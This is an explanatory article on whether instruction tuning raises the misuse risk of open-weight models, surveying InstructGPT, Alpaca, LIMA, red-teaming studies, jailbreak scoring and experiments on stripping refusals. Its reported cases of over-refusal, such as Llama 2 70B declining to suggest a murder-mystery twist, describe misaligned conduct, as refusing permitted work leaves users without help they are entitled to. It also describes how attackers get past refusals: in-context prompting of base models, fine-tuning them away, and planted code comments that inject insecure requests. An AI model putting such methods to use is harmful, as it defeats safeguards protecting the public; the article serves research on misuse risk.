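# Instruction following and the risk of releasing open-weight models

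## Instruction following and the decision to publish weights

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests to the model, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because the developer keeps back the training data and the training code.

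The developer also chooses which version to publish. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Further training, called instruction tuning, produces a model that carries out requests. The instruction-tuned version is more convenient for everyone, including people with harmful purposes. It is less clear whether that should change what a developer publishes, since someone who has the base model's weights may be able to do the instruction tuning themselves.

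### What publishing gives up

A company that serves a model from its own machines can see what people ask of it, change it quickly and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how releasing the weights reduces this control. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

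Hosting sites can delist a model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) this is a real barrier to many casual malicious users. But a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted. Similarly, the developer can publish a repaired version, but users don't have to install it.

Developers also lose most of their ability to monitor a model's use once they publish its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers do not see the use of an open-weight model by default, whether it runs on a home computer or a rented server. Commercial hosts know which models they are running, so some monitoring through them is possible. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs cannot replace monitoring, because a user who controls the machine can switch them off.

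Developers accept these losses because releasing weights also has benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that open-weight models spread power, reduce single points of failure and let safety researchers study the models' internals. People can also adapt them to minority languages, or run them on their own machines so that sensitive data stays on site.

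### From continuing text to answering requests

The standard recipe for instruction tuning comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and released in January 2022. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), compares the two models' responses to a harmless request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began to tell a child's version of the story, in which people went to the moon. GPT-3's response was consistent with its training, which had rewarded only continuing the text, and a web page that opens with one such request might well be a list of them.

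OpenAI's researchers described the training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), usually called the InstructGPT paper. It ran as follows:

1. Hired contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a separate reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer.
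3. The researchers then adjusted the model from step 1 by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The reward model supplied the scores, on 31,000 prompts.

Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. But when the researchers put a few worked examples before each request to GPT-3, the preference for the largest InstructGPT model fell to 71%. Careful prompting therefore recovers part of what instruction tuning provides, so a base model is more useful to someone willing to write such prompts than the moon-landing example suggests.

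The tuning also took little computation. The two tuning runs for the largest model used about 65 petaflop/s-days (one unit is a day's work for a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second), under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI had advantages that an outsider lacks, including about 40 contractors and prompts from real customers. Still, the method does not require an organisation to have trained the model it tunes.

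### Ability, instruction following and refusal

Discussions of whether to release a model's weights often conflate three of its properties. Ability is what the model knows and can do. Instruction following is how reliably it does what the user asks, including keeping to any format and constraints. Refusal is whether it declines a harmful request that it could carry out.

Casper and colleagues cite several studies showing that a model's abilities come mostly from its first, large training run. The InstructGPT researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-3, which could already answer questions about computer code and work in languages other than English, but needed careful prompting and rarely followed a plain instruction to do so. Instruction tuning made such abilities easier to use. It even slightly lowered scores on some standard language tests. The researchers reduced this loss by mixing the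 original kind of training back in, but did not eliminate it on every test.

Models need specific training to refuse requests, and InstructGPT had almost none. It usually followed the user's instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. In a toxicity test, for example, it followed an instruction to be as biased as possible. The researchers called this perhaps their models' greatest limitation and planned to work on refusals later. They recognized that this would be difficult because harm depends on context. A developer may want toxic text to train another system.

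| Model | Ability | Instruction following | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model, such as GPT-3 | High for its generation | Low | None trained |
| The same model after instruction tuning alone, such as InstructGPT | About the same | High | Little |
| The same model after refusal training as well | About the same | High | High, until someone removes it |
| Small instruction-tuned model | Low | Can be high on simple requests | Depends on training |
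| Instruction-tuned model whose developer filtered a dangerous subject out of the training text | Low on that subject | High | Depends on training |

The top row causes the most confusion. A base model that responds to a harmful question with five more questions has not refused, but an experimenter who counts only useful answers will record it as safe. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), described by Casper and colleagues, complicates the bottom row. The model lacked knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them when it received a document containing the answer.

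Researchers measure instruction following with tests that a program can mark. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test, IFEval. It has 541 prompts, built from 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, mentioning a keyword three times, or putting the whole answer in a given data format. On the strictest score, a response passes only if it meets every such instruction in its prompt. In 2023 GPT-4 passed on 77% of prompts and PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, on 43%. Most models now do well on IFEval, as *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) confirms, and researchers have moved to harder tests. One of these, IFBench, has 58 kinds of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*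 (2026). Its makers chose kinds that models had not practised on, to counter what *LIFT* (2026) describes as overfitting to IFEval.

None of the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval tests whether a model refuses a request. A model that refuses every harmful request can therefore score the same as one that refuses none, provided it does not also refuse harmless prompts. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) explains that tests of this type can check only instructions whose fulfilment shows in the output text. For example, a program cannot tell from the output whether a model followed an instruction to read each file separately. Someone who wants help with a crime also cares whether the answer is correct and usable, and hardly at all about its punctuation. A high IFEval score is thus weak evidence that the risk of misuse is either high or low.

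### The InstructGPT paper on misuse and open release

The InstructGPT paper contains an early and clear warning about instruction following from the OpenAI researchers who trained the model. They wrote in the closing discussion that "making language models better at following user intentions also makes them easier to misuse". The misuses they had in mind were generating convincing misinformation and hateful or abusive content. The paper also lists areas where developers should deploy language models only with great care or not at all, including medical diagnosis, political advertising, law enforcement and decisions about credit or housing. It warns that if such models were open-sourced, limiting harmful applications in these and other areas would be challenging without proper regulation.

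The researchers also noted, however, that if only the few organisations that can afford to train large models have access to them, most people are shut out of the field's most advanced technology. They described a middle option, in which the developer runs the model itself and sells access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send it requests. The developer can then restrict uses, watch for abuse, cut off abusers and cap how much text anyone generates. This arrangement reduces transparency and gives more power to the company that sets the limits. The researchers were not neutral between the options, because they worked at OpenAI, which had already chosen this one for GPT-3 and made InstructGPT the default on its API.

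The argument is short and rests more on reasoning than on measurement. It compares a model that follows instructions well with one that follows them badly, on the assumption that both stay as their developers left them. That assumption is fair when a model is available only through an API. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, so the comparison has to include the versions they would produce.

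### Marginal risk

The usual tool for that comparison is marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues defined it in 2024 as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a slightly broader baseline, which takes in all existing models. In the form of a subtraction:

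marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Disputes about instruction tuning are mostly about the second term, the harm that would occur without the release. Suppose a developer has already published a base model and is considering releasing the instruction-tuned version. If outsiders would tune the base model within days and share the result, most of the harm would occur anyway and the marginal risk is small. The marginal risk may be large if nobody else would bother to tune the model or could do it well. Evaluating the instruction-tuned model alone therefore cannot establish its marginal risk, which also depends on what other people would have done without it.

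Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that most of the studies they examined did not clearly assess marginal risk. Marginal risk also has a built-in weakness as a measure, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk while the total grows substantially. For example, a developer could publish a base model one month and the tuned version the next, and describe the risk added by each as small.

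### Four kinds of actor and five ways to release

Different outsiders would use a set of weights differently. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort them into four kinds in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models.

- Ordinary users leave the weights as they are. They rely on existing software to run the model and on published tricks for getting round refusals.
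- Skilled developers have a single machine for computation and use public tools for fine-tuning, that is, for training a finished model a little further.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to retrain the full model, edit it and build it into larger systems.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the original developer.

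Tse and colleagues give more weight to how these groups interact than to any one group. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish the result, which ordinary users can then download without any special skill. The same reasoning applies to instruction tuning, because a base model is awkward for ordinary users only until somebody uploads a tuned copy.

Hardware requirements slow this down for the largest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. Partly for this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The barrier is lower than the purchase price suggests because people can rent processors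 by the hour. It hardly exists for small models, some of which run on a personal computer.

A developer with a finished base model and a finished instruction-tuned model has these options:

- Publish the base model only. Researchers and companies get the raw material, while ordinary users get something awkward to use. Whoever tunes the model decides whether it will refuse anything.
- Publish the instruction-tuned model only, normally with refusal training. Ordinary users get a working assistant that declines some requests, and anyone with the skill can try to remove the refusals.
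- Publish both. This serves research best, because outsiders can compare the two, and it lets an attacker start from whichever is more convenient.
- Stage the access. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks: vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. The framework recommends restricted or staged release for models in the middle of its three risk zones. A developer can stop at any stage before the last one.
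- Publish neither, and offer an API or nothing at all. The developer keeps the ability to monitor, correct and withdraw the model, at the cost in exclusion and concentrated power that OpenAI's researchers described in 2022. Even then its control is incomplete if the API lets customers fine-tune the model, because that too can override the safeguards.

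## Experiments on harmful requests to base and instruction-tuned models

The ideal way to test whether instruction tuning makes harmful output easier to obtain is to train a base model to follow instructions without training it to refuse, then give both versions the same harmful requests. Someone skilled at prompting would write the prompts, since base models need to be prompted differently, and a specialist would judge whether the answers were useful. Each of the main experiments lacks at least one of these features. Several compare a base model with an assistant that has also had refusal training, so they measure the combined effect of instruction tuning and refusal training.

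### Toxic text on request

The InstructGPT researchers made an early comparison of this kind in 2022. They drew 5,000 text openings from a public collection called RealToxicityPrompts, choosing them so that mild and offensive openings were about equally common. Each model continued the openings under three conditions: after an instruction to be respectful, with no instruction, and after an instruction to be biased. An automatic service, the Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these average scores, where "supervised only" means the model after the first step of the recipe, before any reinforcement learning:

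| Instruction | GPT-3, 6B | InstructGPT, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | Supervised only, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.232 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be biased | 0.261 | 0.512 | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic when asked to be respectful and much more toxic when asked to be biased, so its training let users get abusive text as well as polite text, at least from the larger models. Under the biased instruction, InstructGPT's toxicity score was nearly twice GPT-3's at 6 billion parameters, but the scores hardly differed at 1.3 billion, the smallest size (0.263 against 0.250).

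The supervised-only model did not show this effect. Its toxicity score under the biased instruction stayed below GPT-3's, which suggests that reinforcement learning accounts for most of the increase. But the researchers suspected that this model was writing very short or broken text, which would keep its score low whether or not it was following the instruction.

The experiment measures what someone can get with one plain sentence of instruction, not the most toxic text each model could produce. In all the models, the toxicity of the output closely followed the toxicity of the opening, so a person could also get more toxic text from GPT-3 by giving it a more toxic opening. Toxic text also takes no expertise to write, so it is a poor stand-in for help with a weapon or a fraud.

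The InstructGPT paper has one example closer to a crime, a question about how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3 continued it with four more questions, including how to get out of paying for a car and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. InstructGPT's response included a warning that no method was guaranteed, followed by general tips. The researchers attributed this response to their choice to prioritise helpfulness in the training data.

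### Instruction tuning without refusal training

After Meta released the LLaMA base models, many outsiders tuned them in 2023 on public collections of instructions that contained few refusals. The best known was Alpaca. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of such tuning in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 added examples of safe responses to harmful requests, most of them refusals.

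Their tests included 100 malicious instructions, along with smaller and larger sets on hate speech, controversial subjects and physically dangerous advice. The researchers read the first 50 responses to the malicious instructions from a LLaMA 7B model trained without refusal examples, and judged 44 of them unsafe. The same model usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it argued for the claim when told to. A model's answers to questions about its opinions are therefore a poor guide to what it will write on request.

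Training on 500 to 1,000 refusal examples made the models much less harmful, with no visible loss on standard tests of ability. With 2,000 examples, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it becomes to get harmful content out of it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. All the models in their main comparisons were instruction-tuned, so there is no figure for untuned LLaMA to set beside the 44 unsafe answers out of 50. What they did establish is that instruction tuning does not bring refusals with it, and that a few hundred examples can supply them. (How cheaply someone else can take the refusals out again is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

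Official instruction-tuned releases still differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests, so knowing that a model is instruction-tuned is a very poor guide to whether it will refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an instruction-tuned model from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70% of a set of clearly harmful queries. Other developers' tuned models refused at different rates. The developers have not disclosed their training data and methods, so outsiders can't easily tell which part of the training caused the difference.

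### The red-teaming comparison of 2022

Anthropic ran a much larger comparison, in which people attacked the models in conversation. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they had. There were four kinds, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

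- The plain model was a base model with a single example conversation placed before the worker's first message, so that it would reply as an assistant.
- The prompted model was the same base model with 14 example conversations, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model generated 16 replies each time and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
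- The reinforcement-learning model had been through training that rewarded replies which the scoring model rated highly.

Workers scored their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and the scoring model rated the assistant's replies. On both measures, the plain and prompted models were about equally easy to attack, and the rejection-sampling model was particularly hard to attack. It seemed to the researchers to stay harmless by being evasive. Larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack by the scoring model's ratings, but the workers' scores showed no clear trend with size.

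Here the trained assistant came out safer than the plain model, which seems to contradict the toxicity experiment. But Anthropic had trained its assistant to be harmless as well as helpful, while InstructGPT had almost no harmlessness training. Ganguli and colleagues did not test a helpful-only variant, so their results cannot separate the effect of following instructions from the effect of learning to decline some of them. The measurement is also a problem, because the reinforcement-learning model was trained to get high marks from the scoring model. The researchers note that its good marks were therefore expected by design.

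Human ratings were not much more reliable. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with the original workers and each other was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some attacks asked for instructions on making explosives or drugs, and the researchers doubted that crowdworkers could tell a good answer from a bad one.

The results for the plain model, a base model from 2022, are the most informative part of the study for deciding whether to release weights. One sample conversation in the prompt was enough to make the model carry on a dialogue, and crowdworkers then found it no harder to misuse than a model prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour.

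### Scoring refusal separately from usefulness

The difficulty with explosives also applies to other harmful requests. A model can agree to a request and then produce nonsense, which a test that only checks for refusals will count as a successful attack. The problem is worst for base models, which seldom refuse explicitly and often go off topic.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, show how far such counts can mislead. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's refusals, and earlier researchers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that takes in willingness and quality together:

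score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it didn't, while "specific" and "convincing" each range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but is neither specific nor convincing. An answer rated 0.5 for "specific" and 0.75 for "convincing" would score about 0.63.

To check the formula against human judgment, five paid raters marked 1,361 answers that four models had given under 17 jailbreaks. The simplest automatic method, a search for phrases of refusal, overstated the attackers' success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank as strong the jailbreaks that people ranked as weak (a correlation of −0.39). The formula's scores were off by about 0.01 on average, and its ranking agreed well with the human one (0.85).

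"Convincing" is still not the same as correct, and fluent false instructions could score well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using questions that have known answers. They made models refuse to answer questions on mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked whatever came back. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

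jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. If a model originally got 90% right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it, even where they were about equally good at getting past the refusals. The best ones left accuracy nearly intact, so the refusal training cannot have destroyed much ability, and an attacker who picks the method carefully can recover most of what the model could do.

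Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares open-weight models with helpful-only variants made this way. The variants refused far less often and stayed about as accurate on multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model comply more often without reducing its knowledge. However, accuracy showed no clear trend when the models had to write out their answers, and written answers are closer to what a malicious user would want.

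### Base models given suitable context

Users can seek harmful answers from a base model as well as from a model with working refusals, provided they can get the base model to answer. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what they regarded as a common assumption, that a base model's poor instruction following protects it from misuse.

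They put 240 harmful questions, on subjects from fraud to malware, to five base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each question directly, and then again with context that led the model to answer. For comparison they took the instruction-tuned versions of the same models and fine-tuned them for malicious use. GPT-4 marked every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. The averages over the five qualities were:

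| Model | Base, asked directly | Base, with suitable context | Tuned version after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

With suitable context, every base model scored higher than its maliciously fine-tuned counterpart. The direct answers were often relevant but thin, scoring about 1.4 to 2.2 for depth and 1.5 to 2.2 for detail. Model size made little difference within the Llama 2 family.

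The averages can be misleading because they include qualities that matter only if the model has answered. One of the study's other methods gave the base models a fixed context meant to produce a well-behaved assistant. With this context, Llama 2 70B scored 1.22 for relevance, which measures how far it obeyed the malicious request, but 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy. Its average of 3.29 was higher than when the researchers asked it directly, although it gave the user almost nothing. A formula that multiplies by willingness, like that of Souly and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

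The main result holds despite the objection. The base models with context still beat the maliciously fine-tuned ones in all five pairs, whether scored on relevance alone or on detail alone. Two other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 judged factual accuracy, and no expert checked whether the answers would work. The malicious fine-tuning also used very little data, so it may have produced weak models for comparison. Wang and colleagues did not test plain requests on a well-made helpful-only variant, which is what an attacker would get from competent instruction tuning. They showed that a base model is no safeguard, but did not measure how much better a good tuned model would be.

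They also claim that almost anyone could do what they did. That seems too strong for the first person to do it, who has to know how base models behave and write context that suits them. It is more plausible for everyone afterwards, because they can easily copy that text.

### Insecure instructions in code

Base models need little coaxing to write computer programs, since unfinished code naturally invites continuation. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) compared four base and six instruction-tuned open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 fragments of web applications that included a comment with a request for insecure code, as well as 700 ordinary programming tasks.

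In this experiment, unlike the others, the user is innocent, and someone else has planted the comment in code the user borrowed. This is a form of prompt injection, which attackers can also use to make a model leak data. The experiment is still relevant to instruction tuning, because one might expect a model trained more to follow instructions to be more likely to follow a harmful one.

The researchers could not observe obedience directly, so they used vulnerable code as a proxy. They counted a completion as vulnerable if any of five automatic detectors found a weakness of medium severity or worse. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of completions were vulnerable on the fragments with insecure comments, compared with 2% to 5% on the ordinary tasks.

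Base models averaged 86.5% and instruction-tuned models 84.5%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.5 to +9.5 percentage points, which is inside the margin of 10 points that the researchers had set in advance for calling the two groups equivalent. It would have failed a margin of 5. Three of the comparisons were between a base model and its own tuned version:

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference, in points |
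|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 |

Tuning slightly lowered the rate in all three families, so it was clearly not the source of the behaviour.

The proxy can be wrong if a model obeys the comment in a way that the detectors miss, or ignores it and writes insecure code for some other reason. The ordinary tasks also gave the models fewer chances to write insecure code, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap between the two conditions overstates the effect of the comment. This matters less for comparing base with tuned models, because both kinds worked on the same fragments. But if some fragments tended to lead to insecure code regardless of the comment, every model would score high on them, which could hide a real difference in obedience. Without the detector most closely fitted to the requested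 flaws, the rates fell to between 46% and 79%, still far above those for ordinary tasks.

All the tests used one programming language and one web framework, and none of the ten models had undergone heavy safety training. The result probably doesn't apply to requests that models have learned to recognise as harmful. Munir and colleagues give one example from July 2026, in which the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to write a particular flaw and then wrote it as part of an unfinished program. Insecure code looks like any other code, so little in it triggers a refusal.

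### Recent base models that refuse

The assumption in the older experiments that base models do not refuse was reasonable for GPT-3, but it no longer holds for every model. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gives results for 200 harmful requests put directly to matched base and instruction-tuned models. Among the base models, Qwen refused 97.5% of the requests, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. In each family, the instruction-tuned version refused more.

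The suggested explanation is that developers now work on safety during pretraining, by filtering the text or adding examples of safe behaviour. If so, a base model published on its own may already refuse some harmful requests. How much protection these refusals give is uncertain, because the requests in this comparison had no supporting context, and Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that adding context turned thin answers into detailed ones. The refusal rate also does not measure the quality of the other answers. The Ministral base model refused about 30% of the requests, but some of its other responses may have been no more useful than the list of other questions that GPT-3 produced when asked about stealing.

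*Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduces a test suited to base models, which turns existing sets of harmful requests into passages for the model to complete. This is a fairer measure of what a base model will produce for someone who knows how to use one. The paper also argues that adding safety training only at the instruction-tuning stage gives a false sense of safety.

At least one developer seems to have considered the base model riskier to release. Microsoft released Phi-4 only in its instruction-tuned form, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the absence of a base version to safety concerns. One would expect the opposite policy if instruction following were the main danger.

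### Less effort, and sometimes a better answer

Instruction following mainly reduces the skill and effort needed to get a harmful answer. An InstructGPT user got abusive text, or tips on theft, by asking in one plain sentence. A base model user has to supply an opening, an example conversation or a longer piece of context to get something comparable, and has to know to do this. This hinders casual users but is only a small obstacle for anyone who works with language models, and it seems not to be an obstacle at all in code completion.

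An instruction-tuned model usually also gives a better answer than its base model to the same plain request, since the base model may not answer at all. Much of that advantage disappears once the user supplies good context. Harmless tests of knowledge offer limited evidence of the same pattern. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* compares five matched pairs, from Mistral 7B to LLaMA 3 70B, on questions about real-world statistics, and the instruction-tuned model does as well as its base version or better in every pair. Part of any lead may come from answering in the expected form, because the test is made of questions, but tuning may sometimes improve the substance too.

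The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Nearly all these experiments score a single answer or a short conversation, and many of the models are several generations old. A person who needs help diagnosing mistakes and revising plans over days would have to keep rebuilding the context for a base model, so instruction following might matter much more than it does for one question. Tests of single answers can't settle this, but trials in which people attempt a whole task with a model's help come closer.

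## Experiments on adding instruction following and removing refusals

Someone who downloads a model's weights can train a base model to follow instructions or train an instruction-tuned model to stop refusing requests. The cheaper these changes are, the less it matters which version the developer released. The changes differ in cost and in how much of the model's ability they preserve.

### Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model for $600

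In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in March 2023 that adding instruction following to a model could cost less than $600. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. For less than $500 in API fees, they had text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, generate 52,000 different instructions with answers in the same style. They then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on these examples for three hours on eight high-end processors, which would cost under $100 to rent.

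Five student members of the group then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The tasks were single everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, so the near tie is weak evidence of how the models compare on harder work. The group also noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, the model it had learned from. For example, it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

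The $600 paid only for the last stage of the work. Alpaca also needed a good base model, which Meta had supplied, and a good instruction-tuned model to copy, which OpenAI had built and was selling access to. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), some researchers thought such copying drastically improved a small model's answers, while others thought it made the answers look better but did little for their accuracy.

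Fine-tuning also came to require fewer computing resources. One method that Chan and colleagues survey trains only a small set of added parameters. For GPT-3, it cut the number of parameters to train by a factor of about 10,000, apparently with no loss of performance. Also storing the model's numbers less precisely reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold.

Taori and colleagues released the recipe and data immediately, planned to release the weights after asking Meta for guidance, and published their reasoning. They acknowledged that the recipe would show bad actors, as well as researchers, what was feasible, but weighed this against the benefits to academic research and the chance that others would start work on defences sooner. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add minimal further risk because the recipe was so simple.

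This argument from marginal risk is a good one when applied to people who can follow the recipe. It is weaker for ordinary users, who might download a finished model but would not rent eight processors to make one. Each release had also shifted the baseline for judging marginal risk. Meta's base model made the recipe possible, and the recipe then became the reason to think that releasing the weights would add little risk.

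The group's public demo had more protection than the recipe. It filtered out harmful content and added a hidden watermark to Alpaca's outputs, though the group acknowledged that people could avoid both by training their own model. The group later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, but it could not have withdrawn the recipe in the same way.

### A thousand examples, or three

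Teaching a model to follow instructions takes far fewer examples than Alpaca's 52,000. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) trained LLaMA 65B on only 1,000, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases and those of text-davinci-003 in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the Alpaca data. The researchers explained these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

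LIMA also found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times more examples from the same source did not improve its answers, but training it on more varied questions and better-written answers did. The main requirement for LIMA was therefore the effort of choosing and writing the examples, which the paper describes as considerable and hard to scale up.

A user can get much of the same effect without training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. The researchers had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests. At each point in an answer, they checked how the base model would have ranked the word (or piece of a word) that the tuned model chose. It was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly matters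 of style, such as greetings, linking words, warnings and the openings of refusals.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. At each point, the base model was given the tuned model's answer so far, so the test shows that a base model will continue a good answer that has already been started, but on its own it may never start one. The models differed most in the first few words, which often determine whether a model answers at all.

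Lin and colleagues then supplied that beginning themselves. They put a general description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges before each request, about 670 words in all, and used the same text every time. One of the examples answered a question about how to torture a friend with ethical warnings and constructive suggestions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests. Its scores for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

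| Model | Base, simple template | Base, with three examples | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

With the examples, all three base models scored higher than the official tuned versions. Other tuning could do better than the official versions, though. Vicuna, which another group had tuned from Llama 2 7B, scored 4.43. Some of the official models had also been heavily trained to refuse requests, and the Llama 2 70B version declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

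### Why so little training is enough

If the ability to follow instructions is already in the base model, even badly designed training might bring it out. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing the instructions from the training data. Ordinary instruction tuning increases p(response | instruction), the probability of a good response given the instruction. The paper's method increases only p(response), by training the model on about a thousand good responses without their instructions.

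A judging model compared answers from Llama 2 7B with those of a normally tuned model, where winning 50% of comparisons would mean equal quality. Llama 2 7B won 43.3% after training on answers alone, while the untuned base model won 2.4%.

A second test helps explain this. The researchers paired each instruction with its own answer and with an answer to a different instruction, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The Llama 2 base model rated the matching answer more probable 80.4% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model could already match answers to instructions, and only needed to learn to respond with an answer.

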